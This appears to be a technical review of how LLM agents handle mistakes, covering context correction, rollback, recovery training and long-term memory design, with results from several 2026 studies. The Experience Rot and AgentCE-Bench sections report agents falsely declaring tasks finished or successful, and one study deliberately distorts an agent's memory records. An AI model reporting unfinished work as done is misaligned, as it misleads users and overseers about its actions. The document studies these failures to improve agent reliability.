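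The later agents in the two chains had different information. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chain, they received the original question and every earlier answer, and the questions tested general knowledge, so the models could judge the answers themselves. In the financial pipeline, the Reviewer had neither the filing nor any way of knowing Boeing's costs. This probably explains much of the difference in results, although nobody has tested both designs on the same task.

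An agent should therefore check a fact before a calculation, a summary or an action replaces it, while someone can still compare it with a source. So the calendar agent should check Reyes's time zone before converting the time. An old email could show that "Eastern time" is wrong for her, but the converted time, "15:00" in a London calendar, looks the same whether or not anyone has checked where she lives.

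## Handling mistakes that are already in the context window

Even frequent checks miss some mistakes, so an agent or its user will sometimes discover one many steps later. The harness, which controls what the model reads next, can then leave the history as it is, change it, or go back to a point before the mistake. Most of these options change only the history and do not undo the effects of the agent's actions.

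| Option | What it needs | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the history alone | Nothing | The next result will expose the mistake, as a failed test does | The agent builds on the mistake |
| Delete or rewrite the mistake | Knowing which steps were wrong | Nothing outside the text depends on them | The history no longer matches the world |
| Keep only recent turns | A task whose current state fits in those turns | Repetitive work, such as keeping a total | The agent loses older facts it needs |
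| Summarise | A summary that is accurate about what is done and what isn't | Tasks that outgrow the context window | The summary keeps the mistake and drops the evidence |
| Add a correction | The right value | Someone or something can supply that value | The agent ignores the correction or soon forgets it |
| Restore history and environment | Saved copies of both | The harness can undo all the effects | Messages and payments stay sent |

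### Shorter histories and self-checks

A sliding window keeps only the most recent turns in the context. Sinha and colleagues tried this on their running-sum task, and Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer as they shortened the window, presumably because the context contained fewer of its own errors. But this task needs almost no history, because the latest total sums up all the earlier turns. The calendar agent would do badly if the window dropped the instruction that the call should be at ten Reyes's time. A window also can't correct a wrong total, because the latest total always stays in the window.

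Sinha and colleagues also told models to check the previous total before handling each new number, and to add up all the numbers again if necessary. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, when they reasoned step by step, but the checks filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check itself. This isn't very surprising, since adding up the whole list again is a longer version of the task the model had got wrong.

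### Adding a correction

If the harness has the right value, it can put that value in the context. Serval tested this on the altered count that Qwen3-8B had never corrected by itself in the ledger task. When a line giving the last valid count came before every message, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs.

Serval then made the task harder by inserting irrelevant text before every message. Over 200 steps, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs. It went wrong in 19 runs with a neutral text of the same length as the reminder, and in none with the reminder.

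A single reminder after the first error worked much less well. In the 14 runs with enough steps left to judge, the model never recovered in five, recovered only briefly in one, recovered but later relapsed in four, and stayed correct in four. One correction apparently wasn't enough to overcome the influence of the wrong counts in its history. This was a small model that didn't reason before answering, so a stronger one might need fewer reminders. The reminders came from a program that always had the right count, and a builder who has such a program might not need the model to count at all.

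### A corrected history over an uncorrected world

Serval's count existed only in the conversation, but an agent's mistake often changes something outside it. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents mid-task and saved both the history and the exact state of the environment. They could then edit one, leave the other unchanged, and have a model continue from there.

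Their first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by querying tools to find the right meal or venue for each empty slot. The researchers used 319 saved states, each about two-thirds of the way through a task, in which an agent had entered a wrong value and the tool had accepted it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from every state for up to 24 steps. The score was the share of the next few unfinished slots that held the right value at the end. A slot with a wrong value counted as unfinished.

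Each model continued from four versions of the history, with the same grid and the same wrong value in it every time:

| Version of the history | Slots right at the end |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a neutral note | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a truthful note with the right value | 65.8% |
| Wrong entry rewritten as a correct, completed one | 43.7% |

The truthful note identified the wrong entry, gave the right value and stated that the grid still held the wrong one. It raised the score by 15.2 percentage points over the neutral note. In the rewritten version, the agent's own call contained the right value, the tool confirmed it, and no trace of the error remained. Yet the models did 6.4 points worse than with the unedited history. Both effects appeared in both models.

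The researchers included the neutral note to check whether any extra message would help, regardless of its content. It stated that it contained no guidance, and it had the same position and sender role as the truthful note. They matched its length largely by repeating the letter "a", and also padded the unedited and rewritten histories to the same length. The neutral note made no detectable difference here, but in a separate experiment on AppWorld, a similar note raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 6.7 points. A builder who tests a note without this control could mistake the effect of adding a message for the effect of its content.

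Writing the truthful note requires knowing the right value, which the researchers took from the benchmark's answer key. In a further experiment on the same states, a note that identified the wrong entry but gave no replacement did not detectably help. The right value alone raised the score by 11.7 points over the unedited history, compared with 16.5 for the full note. Most of the benefit therefore came from the answer, so we shouldn't expect a similar gain from a harness that can only detect errors.

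Most of the benefit, 11.6 of the 15.2 points, came from the slot that the note corrected. In the 47 states where that slot was not scored, the note raised GPT-5.5's score and lowered Claude Sonnet 5's.

### Why the rewritten history did worse

If the models had copied values from their context, the rewritten history should have helped, because it contained the right value in place of the wrong one. Self-conditioning would also have led to a small gain, since the rewritten history contained one fewer error.

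A more plausible explanation is that the models used the history to work out what was left to do. The rewritten history marked the slot as done, so they had no reason to return to it. But this explains only part of the loss, because that slot contributed 2.3 of the 6.4 points. The other 4.1 came from slots that the edit never mentioned, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for those losses.

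The comparison between the truthful note and the rewritten entry is also weak because they differed in more than truthfulness. The note came as a user message, while the rewritten value appeared in the agent's own call. Earlier work found that models notice an error more readily when someone else appears to have made it, which could favour the note whether or not it was true. The two versions also differed in whether the wrong value stayed visible and whether any work seemed to remain. The researchers did not test a false note or a truthful edit to the original entry, both of which would be needed to separate the effect of truthfulness from these other differences.

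In a follow-up, the history falsely claimed success for one of two slots, and the researchers repaired one of the two in the grid. On slots that were neither mentioned nor repaired, the models did 4.6 points better when the claim and the repair concerned the same slot. This suggests that agreement between the history and the grid matters in itself, because no version revealed the answers to the scored slots. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the researchers could not finish collecting the data, nearly all of the effect came from one of the two slots, and the lower end of the estimate fell just short of the 3 points they had set in advance as a meaningful difference.

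The limit of 24 steps is less of a worry. The models used all 24 in 71% of runs, so some might have corrected more slots with more steps. But the gap between the effects of the note and the rewrite was already 26 points after six steps, when almost every run was still going, compared with 22 at the end.

### Receipts that contradict the database

In the second experiment, the researchers ran an agent on 65 AppWorld tasks and stopped it after its first successful change to the data, such as saving a draft email. They then set the database to its state before or after the change. Independently, they either kept the original success receipt or replaced it with an error message stating that the operation had failed and no data had changed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from each combination, for 1,040 runs in all. The table shows the share of runs that completed the whole task.

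| Receipt in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

The models completed 45% or 49% of tasks with a true receipt, but only 28% with a false success receipt and 38% with a false failure receipt.

The models did not rely entirely on the receipts. After a success receipt, they repeated the original request in 53% of runs if the change was missing and in 10% if it was there, so they often detected the actual state of the database. After a false failure receipt, Claude Sonnet 5 added a second copy of the record in 51% of runs on the 40 tasks where the original change had added one, compared with 4% after a true success receipt. Duplicating a payment or an order, rather than a draft email, would be expensive.

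Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the experiment with six more models. In seven of the eight models, the advantage of a success receipt over a failure receipt was greater when the change was present. This held in six models at the stricter significance level the researchers had chosen. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which repeated the request in more than half of its runs in every condition.

Besides differing in whether they were true, the two receipts differed in content. The failure receipt included an explicit statement that no data had changed, while the success receipt was the app's normal confirmation, sometimes with an ID that the agent could use later. This may explain part of the effect, including the duplicate records. The researchers also had to create these contradictions, since all 72 successful writes in their original AppWorld runs had taken effect. On AgentCE-Bench, agents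 declared 1,074 of the original runs finished, and 393 of these had, without any interference, left a wrong value in the grid that a receipt had confirmed.

Each of these edits changed one entry or receipt, or added one note, so they don't directly measure the effect of a harness summarising a whole history. But a summary usually lists completed work, and a line such as "Set Tuesday's venue" has much the same form as the rewritten entry. It will mislead a later step if the entry was wrong. Pakhomov and colleagues also cite research in which compaction silently dropped constraints set during a session. They recommend testing a summarising method before use by applying it to saved states, restoring the environment and measuring whether the agent still completes the task.

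### When a clean history helps

These results seem to conflict with those of Sinha and colleagues, whose models were more accurate when the researchers replaced wrong totals in the history with right ones. But the total in their running-sum task existed only in the text, so correcting the text also corrected the state of the task. The researchers who ran the grid task corrected the text but left the grid wrong.

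Pakhomov and colleagues tested this difference on the same 319 states by repairing the grid in some runs. Rewriting the history lowered scores by 5.5 points when the grid was still wrong and by 1.6 points, which could be chance, when it had been repaired. The 1.6-point drop is an average, and results differed between models. After the repair, Claude Sonnet 5 scored slightly higher with the rewritten history, though not detectably so, while GPT-5.5 still scored 5.5 points lower. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is not included in the average, scored 7.5 points lower.

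So repairing the environment made a rewritten history less harmful on average, but no model clearly benefited from the rewriting. One reason may be that self-conditioning grows with the share of errors in the history, and removing one error from a long history, such as one with 391 messages, barely changes that share. The case for deleting errors is therefore strongest when there are many of them and they exist only in the text, such as a series of wrong calculations that the agent never used.

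### Returning to an earlier point

Rollback, also called rewinding, restores the conversation history and the environment together, so they can't contradict each other. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the conversation and the agent's workspace files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a short account of the failed attempt. The system then restores both to that point and adds the account to the conversation.

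The researchers tested this on 82 long engineering tasks that they had adapted from existing benchmarks. After each submission, a program reported the first requirement that the agent had not met. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it had to continue from wherever it was, and 87.8% when it could rewind. Removing one part of the system at a time gave these results:

| What the agent got when it rewound | Tasks completed |
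|---|---|
| Earlier conversation, earlier files and account of the failure | 87.8% |
| Earlier conversation and account, but current files | 43.9% |
| Earlier files and account, but current conversation | 65.9% |
| Earlier conversation and files, but no account | 51.2% |
| No rewinding | 62.2% |

Restoring the conversation without the files was worse than not rewinding at all. This fits the findings of Pakhomov and colleagues, since the agent again had a clean history while its mistakes remained in the environment. Restoring both without an account of the failure was also worse than not rewinding. An agent with no record of its mistake can repeat it, so the history should keep some information about the failed attempt even when the environment has been restored.

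Rewinding can undo an agent's mistake without losing the work it did beforehand. In one task, an agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, including six deliberately malformed ones that it had to leave unchanged. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. An agent that carried on made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that started again got the originals back but lost its finished repairs, and failed in 26 restarts. The agent that could rewind went back to just before the cataloguing, kept its repairs and completed the task.

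Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs in which GPT-5.4 had failed and continued each from the point of failure. The agent completed the task in only 30% of them when it could rewind, and in 8% when it couldn't. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that the researchers had not adapted, rewinding raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

The system can restore files in the workspace, but it can't undo network requests or changes to outside services. If the calendar agent rewinds after sending Reyes an invitation, she still has the invitation. To return to an earlier point, AgentRewind restores the earlier steps from a log without running them again. Some other systems, such as GA-Rollback, reset the environment and replay the actions, which could send an email twice.

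An agent also has to recognise when to go back. In *Travel Back To Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-4B a rewind command in games and simulated environments. Before the model was trained to use the command, having it made little difference and often slightly worsened results. The researchers then trained the model with rewards for continuing well after a rewind and for writing useful reflections on abandoned attempts. With the command, the trained model's success rate rose from 76.6% to 87.5% in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and from 58.8% to 63.5% in MineSweeper. GPT-5.4 benefited in AgentRewind without this training, perhaps because it is a much stronger model and a program kept reporting which requirement it had failed.

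The trained model succeeded in 95.3% of MineSweeper games when it could also go back after losing, for up to three attempts within the same limit on model calls. A player who goes back after hitting a mine knows where that mine is, so this figure depends on being able to undo a loss. Ye and colleagues warn that restoring a benchmark's state is not the same as reversing real consequences.

Their work also supports summarising a failed attempt instead of keeping all of it. When they replaced the short reflections with the full text of the abandoned attempts, three-attempt success in MineSweeper fell from 95.3% to 69.7%.

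### Training agents to recover without going back

When an agent can't rewind, it has to notice its mistake and repair the damage. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) measured how often the small model Qwen3-8B did this on two tests of tool use, with GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge. The judge found at least one error in 84% of trajectories. The agent later corrected 18.7% of its erroneous steps, and it corrected every error in only 14.2% of the trajectories that contained errors. An error counted as corrected only if the trajectory confirmed the repair, not if the agent merely claimed to have fixed it.

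ReflectPO is a reinforcement learning method that gives an agent practice at recovering from mistakes. The agent attempts each task eight times, and the software saves the state of the environment during each attempt. The software then looks for points where attempts that began the same way led to different scores, and for attempts where the agent got stuck in a loop. A stronger model reads these passages and writes a hint. The software restores the environment to its state after the doubtful steps, including any damage they did, and the agent continues with the hint in its context.

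In one training task, an agent had to approve or reject product reviews, and it declared the work finished while a review was still pending. A hint pointed to that review, and the new attempt scored 0.92, up from 0.75. Training rewards the new actions according to this difference. When the software updates the model, it removes the hint from the text so the model learns to take the same actions without help.

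The average score on the two tests rose from 39.6 to 45.4 for Qwen3-8B and from 33.2 to 36.6 for Qwen3-4B. For the larger model, about 1.7 of the 5.7 points came from ordinary reinforcement learning, 1.9 from a better method of working out which actions deserved credit, and 2.1 from practice at recovering from errors. The share of mistaken steps that the agent corrected was only 2.5 points higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning, and the trained agent still left most of its errors uncorrected.

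Li and Cai describe an agent that recovered from its own mistake. A user wanted a budget limit in dollars equivalent to 20,000 RMB. The agent requested the conversion and set the limit in the same step, so it entered 20,000 instead of the converted amount. After the conversion returned 2,857.14, the agent corrected the limit. The error was fairly easy to catch because both numbers appeared side by side, and fairly easy to repair because the agent could overwrite the limit.

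### Inspect, repair, then correct

None of these experiments tested a complete procedure for dealing with a mistake, but together they support a particular order.

The agent should check the current state of its environment before it changes anything. When the calendar agent learns that Reyes lives in Denver, it should search the calendar for every booking with her instead of relying on its own history, which may not mention all four. It should also check after a request returns an error or no answer, because the change may have gone through anyway and repeating it could create a duplicate.

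The agent should then repair what it finds. If the harness can undo every effect of the mistake, the simplest repair is to restore an earlier point, though this also removes any good work done since then. Otherwise the agent has to take new actions to correct the effects of the old ones. Here it would move the four calls from 15:00 to 17:00 London time and send Reyes new invitations. If it knows only that Eastern time is wrong, it should find out the right time zone before moving anything. If it can't repair something, the history should keep the mistake visible and make clear that its effects remain.

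The harness should correct the record only after that, preferably by adding a note and not by rewriting the old steps as if they had been right. The note should give the mistake, the right value, what the agent has repaired and what remains to be done. For example, it could read, "Eastern time was wrong. Reyes is in Denver. All four calls have been moved to 17:00 London time, and new invitations have been sent." Once the note is in place, the harness can save space by removing a long series of failed attempts. In a long task, it may have to repeat the right value near the latest message, as Serval did.

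The order of repair and correction matters most if something interrupts the work. If the agent corrects the record first and then fails to make the repair, its history shows no problem even though the problem remains. In the AppWorld experiment, that kind of mismatch lowered the score by 17 points. If the agent stops after the repair but before the correction, its history still shows a problem it has already solved, and that kind of mismatch lowered the score by 10 points. The second case is still dangerous if the repair was a refund, because the agent may pay it again, so it should check the account before it retries.

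## Deciding what an agent keeps in long-term memory

Correcting a mistake in the context window doesn't change what the agent has saved in external memory, such as the calendar agent's note about Dana Reyes. A builder therefore has to decide what an agent may save, how to label it, and when to recheck or delete it.

### How errors get into memory

After a task, the harness saves the whole trajectory to long-term memory, or saves a shorter text inferred from it, such as a fact, a summary or a rule. When a new task arrives, the harness retrieves the stored entries that most resemble it and puts them into the context. The agent acts on them and produces a new trajectory, which the harness may store too.

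An entry can be misleading from the start, even if the agent made no mistake in the run it describes. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested 11 current models on 256 invented office tasks, each with two tools that did the same job. One tool had worked in 80% to 93% of its past runs and the other in 50% to 70%. In a scripted earlier run, an agent chose the better tool, which failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model read it and chose a tool for the next run. These sessions could also see both tools' records, but they chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead.

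The effect was about 18 percentage points when the records included no information on whether failures were independent, and 4 points when failures were labeled as independent. Avoiding the better tool is clearly a mistake only in the second case, because otherwise a recent failure can be a sign of a current fault. Six models showed a clear effect. For the other five, all Claude or GPT models, it was below 10 points.

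The instructions for writing lessons came from a published memory system, which has one for successes and another for failures. The rate fell from 11.6% to 3.1% when a single instruction replaced these two and also let the model write that nothing needed to change.

Once an error is in memory, later updates often leave it there. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers distorted records in an agent's memory during a long dialogue. By the end, 80% of the distortions remained. The distortions raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers quoted the distorted record.

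Retrieval can also cause errors, because an entry that was right for one task may not apply to a similar one. If the agent follows the entry anyway, it makes a new mistake, and the harness may store that trajectory too.

### Experience-following

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. They call this experience-following. It helps when the stored output was right, but it also leads the agent to repeat stored errors.

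They studied three agents. One answers questions about health records by writing code, one (AgentDriver) plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, which is now old, but the pattern also appeared in AgentDriver with two larger models. Each agent began with 100 or 180 stored examples and worked through at least 1,200 tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right under four rules for adding new runs to memory.

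| Runs added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Saving every run was worse than saving none for two of the three agents and made almost no difference for the third. Letting a language model choose which runs to save worked well for the health records agent, but was still worse than saving nothing for the driving agent. The strict check worked best for all three, but it used the benchmarks' correct answers, which a person or a program would have to supply for a deployed agent.

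Xiong and colleagues tested how much the stored errors mattered by running a control on AgentDriver. The agent retrieved the same past situations, but each came with the correct path instead of the one it had driven. The agent performed better from the start with the correct paths. When it saved everything, or whatever a language model approved, the gap widened as it completed more tasks. Since the retrieved situations were the same, the errors in the stored paths must account for the difference.

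With the strict check, the agent performed worse than the error-free version at first, but it gradually caught up and was slightly ahead after about 2,000 tasks. The stored paths could therefore contain some errors and still be good enough to imitate.

### Deleting entries

Xiong and colleagues also tested rules for deletion. The simplest rule removed entries that the agent had rarely retrieved in the last few hundred tasks. This shrank the memory by 60% to 85% and lowered the success rate by at most 1.5 percentage points, so most of what the agents had saved was redundant.

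Another rule removed an entry if the agent had retrieved it about five or more times and the average result was poor. When results were judged against the correct answers, success rose by 3.8 points for health records, 0.9 for driving and 4.3 for network attacks. When a language model judged them, success rose by 0.7 points for health records but fell by 3.0 for driving and 7.6 for network attacks. The judge also chose which runs to save, so a weak one does harm at both steps.

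Neither rule would remove the note about Reyes. The agent retrieves it every few days, so it never looks unused, and the calendar returns a success message each time, so its results look perfect. A rule based on results can also delete a good entry that the agent retrieves mostly for hard tasks.

### Error reproduction

Even deleting the right entry may not remove the error. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a deleted rule can return. Suppose the harness has stored the four trajectories in which the calendar agent booked Reyes at 15:00, and someone then deletes the note about Eastern time. The harness later prompts the model to write down what it has learned about her. The model finds four apparently successful bookings and writes a new entry repeating the old error, that Reyes prefers calls at 15:00 London time.

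Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. They break down the probability that it happens when a model writes a new rule:

probability = q × α × η

Here q is the chance that the model bases a new rule on a trajectory produced with a faulty rule in the context, α is the chance that the new rule is then faulty too, and η is the chance that a faulty new rule is saved to memory. If these were 40%, 50% and 20%, then 4% of new rules would be faulty rules that came from such trajectories and were saved. A builder can lower q by excluding suspect trajectories, and η by testing rules before saving them.

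### Anti-Persistence

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy, Anti-Persistence, that makes η zero by never storing inferred rules. The harness keeps only trajectories and their outcomes. For each new task, it retrieves a few similar trajectories. It can show them to the agent unchanged, or ask a model to extract either useful actions or a general plan from the successes, or warnings from the failures. The harness deletes any extracted guidance after the task.

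To choose among the four methods, the harness looks at up to ten similar past tasks and usually picks the method with the highest score:

score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of past tasks the harness looked at, and n is the number of those tasks in which it used the method. A success earns 1 point, less 0.05 if the method needed an extra model call. The second term favours methods that the harness has rarely tried. With N = 10, it adds 0.54 for a method used twice and 0.38 for one used four times.

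Wang and colleagues tested this on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and simulated school science experiments (ScienceWorld). In each of ten rounds, each agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The table gives the percentage of separate test tasks each agent completed after the final round. ReAct is an agent without long-term memory, Reflexion stores its reflections on failed attempts, and ExpeL stores rules drawn from past successes and failures.

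| Model and tasks | ReAct | Reflexion | ExpeL | Trajectories only | Rules only | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 46.7 | 7.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 38.0 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 22.8 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
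| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 98.0 | 96.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 50.0 | 38.6 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 44.5 | 51.3 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 40.6 | 52.9 | 45.0 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

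Memory can harm an agent's performance. With Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, ExpeL completed 7.2% of the tasks, compared with 29.3% for ReAct. But with Qwen3-Coder-Next on the same tasks, ExpeL completed 88.0% and ReAct 70.4%, so whether memory helps or harms depends on the model. On average, every kind of memory was better than none.

Anti-Persistence had the best result in seven of the nine rows. With Gemma-4-31B, Reflexion did slightly better on ALFWorld, and storing both trajectories and rules did slightly better on ScienceWorld. Both differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Anti-Persistence also averaged the fewest model calls of the four memory designs in the last columns.

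### Evidence for the mechanism

The best evidence for discarding guidance comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared a harness that deleted it after each task with an otherwise identical one that stored it for later tasks. Deleting the guidance raised the success rate in all four settings, by 28.0 and 12.3 percentage points with Llama-4-Scout and by 3.3 and 6.7 with Qwen3-Coder-Next.

This doesn't show that error reproduction was the cause. A bad rule does harm whenever the agent retrieves it, even if no model infers it again, and a good rule may not suit the next task. Either problem would make storing rules worse than deleting them.

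Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether suspect rules lead to more suspect rules. They marked a rule as suspect if agents did worse on tasks where they had retrieved it. In most of six settings, new rules were more often suspect if they came from trajectories with a suspect rule in the context. But some rules may have been marked as suspect only because agents retrieved them on harder tasks. The researchers also lacked the group sizes needed to judge whether the differences were due to chance, and they say the result can't establish cause.

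In another experiment, an agent attempted 30 AppWorld tasks with useful skills, deliberately wrong skills or none. It completed 40% with useful skills, 23% with none and 20% with wrong ones. The gap between wrong skills and none is only about one task. The skills also never changed during the experiment, so it couldn't test whether an error returns after being removed. A better test would delete a faulty rule and compare what a model infers from trajectories produced with and without that rule. Error reproduction is a plausible mechanism, but there is little direct evidence for it so far.

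Even good rules didn't always help. When GPT-5.5 screened new rules before an agent saved them, the success rate on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

Keeping only trajectories has its own risks, as AgentDriver's stored paths showed, and even successful trajectories can mislead an agent. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 72.4% without retrieved memory to 20.1% when it was given records of successful runs. The plans in these records were sound, but some commands were in an older format. Converting those commands, which changed only 19 of 877 lines, raised the success rate with memory to 82.1%.

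### Experience Rot

Memory can also become wrong after the agent has saved it. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, studied what happens when a tool changes without producing an error. In one test, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renames the field "guests". For the next meeting, the tool description lists "guests", but the agent writes "attendees" again. The service ignores the unknown field and accepts the request. The agent reports that it has scheduled the meeting, but the stored meeting has no participants.

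The researchers built a small calendar, a task list and a mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. They tested six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3, on a final task. In some runs, the model first completed a similar task with either the same version of the service or the other one. In the rest, it had no earlier task.

In some runs the documentation left out details, such as which end of a 1-to-4 priority scale is highest. Without experience, the agents had to guess, and they succeeded in 63% of runs. Their success rate rose to 100% with experience from the same version and fell to 23% with experience from the other version.

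With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of runs, depending on the kind of change. Those with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49%, although they could have looked up the answer. At most 6% of agents with experience searched the documentation before acting, whether their experience was current or not. In 347 of the 348 runs that failed with outdated experience, the agent finished by reporting that the task was done.

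Outdated experience did the most harm when the earlier task was still in the conversation, where it lowered success by 53 percentage points compared with valid experience. The drop was 20 to 30 points when the experience came from a memory file, retrieved notes or a saved script. Agents with outdated experience also did worse as they accumulated more of it, succeeding in 46% of runs after one earlier task in the conversation and 26% after ten.

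Xu and colleagues tried several remedies while the outdated experience was in the conversation. The table shows the success rate, with the average number of model calls per task in brackets.

| Remedy | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% (4.0) | 23% (4.8) |
| A version number and a notice that the service had changed | 50% (3.9) | Not tested |
| An instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29% (4.0) | Not tested |
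| The same instruction next to the request | 99% (3.7) | 25% (5.1) |
| An instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% (6.5) | 69% (10.6) |
| A service that returns what it has stored after each change | 79% (4.6) | Not tested |

Announcing the change barely helped. The instruction to read the documentation failed when it was placed in the system prompt, because the agents followed it in the earlier task but almost never in the final one. It worked when it was placed next to the request, but only if the documentation contained the answer.

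Reading back the result was the only remedy that helped much with incomplete documentation. It took 6.5 calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation, compared with 2.9 and 3.1 for tasks with valid experience. However, the agent usually had a mistake to correct in those longer runs, so reading back should take fewer calls when nothing has changed. A service that returned the stored result required fewer calls, but in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a visibly wrong result and did nothing about it.

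The tasks were short, and the agents ran in a very simple harness. The services were artificial, and each changed in only one way. Qwen3.8-Flash read back its work without being told to and succeeded in 93% of runs where its experience was outdated and the documentation was incomplete, so a model's habits matter a great deal.

### The case for keeping memory

The results with valid experience also support keeping memories. When documentation is incomplete, an agent with experience succeeds in 100% of tasks if the tool is unchanged and 23% if it has changed, compared with 63% for an agent without experience. Experience therefore helps on average as long as the chance that the tool has changed is below 48%. Most tools change much less often than that between two uses, so an agent that forgot everything would usually do worse. This assumes that all failures are equally harmful, but a failure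 that the agent reports as a success may well do more harm.

*Remember Me, Refine Me* (Cao, Deng et al., 2025) shows that an agent can benefit from stored lessons. In the paper's system, ReMe, an agent attempts each training task eight times, and a model draws lessons from the successes, the failures and the differences between them. A model then checks the lessons, and the system removes near-duplicates. Each lesson includes a description of when to use it, which the system compares with new tasks to decide what to retrieve.

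ReMe continues to learn afterwards by saving lessons from successful runs. After a failure, it suggests what to change and lets the agent retry up to three times, and it saves the suggestion only if a retry succeeds. It deletes a lesson if the agent has retrieved it at least five times and succeeded in no more than half of those tasks.

The table gives the average success rate over two benchmarks, AppWorld and BFCL-V3, a test of tool use.

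| Model | No memory | ReMe, fixed lessons | ReMe, updated lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 27.7% | 30.8% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.6% | 38.6% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.9% | 43.8% | 49.1% |

In Cao and colleagues' tests on BFCL-V3, Qwen3-8B failed 62 tasks without memory and 47 with ReMe, which fixed 17 failures and caused 2 new ones. With ReMe, the 8B model solved a slightly larger share of tasks at least once in four attempts than the 14B model did without memory (55.0% against 54.7%), but its average success rate was slightly lower (34.9% against 35.6%). Their report that the 8B model overtook the 14B model therefore holds only for the first measure.

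Selecting which lessons to save also helped here. Qwen3-8B averaged 40.3% on BFCL-V3 without memory, 40.8% when it saved lessons from every new run, and 44.3% when it saved lessons only from successful runs. Two other memory systems, A-Mem and LangMem, barely changed its average across the two benchmarks.

ReMe helped even though it stores inferred lessons, which Anti-Persistence never does. We can't tell which design is better, because the two papers used different models and mostly different tasks, and Wang and colleagues didn't test ReMe. ReMe's experiments also had no tools that changed silently, and its rules for saving and deleting memories depend on knowing whether a run succeeded.

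Some evidence also comes from ordinary use. In a randomised comparison, GitHub (2026) found that developers accepted 90% of the code changes its Copilot coding agent proposed when the agent had memory, and 83% when it didn't. GitHub tells the agent to check a memory before using it.

### What to admit

An agent shouldn't save a conclusion merely because the task seemed to go well. If a program or a person can confirm the result, the harness should save only confirmed results. If neither can, the experiments by Xiong and colleagues suggest that a language model's approval is a poor substitute for confirmation in some tasks, so the builder should test whether saving what the model approves works better than saving nothing. The instructions for writing memories should also let the model save nothing, since a failure may have been bad luck.

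General rules need a stricter test than single facts, because they affect more tasks. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, found that broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, both on tasks that only looked similar and on tasks the agent could already do. In their system, each proposed rule has to state when it applies, what the agent should do differently and what result to expect. The system adds the rule temporarily and saves it only if it passes three tests:

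- it improves results on new tasks where it should help;
- it rarely fails on tasks designed to expose cases where it shouldn't apply;
- it does little damage on tasks that the agent already solved.

If a rule helps but applies too widely, the system narrows it once and tests it again. With this procedure, 3.6% of the saved rules were harmful. The procedure needs tasks whose results a program can check, and running them takes time, so it is better suited to a rule that many agents will use than to a note about one client.

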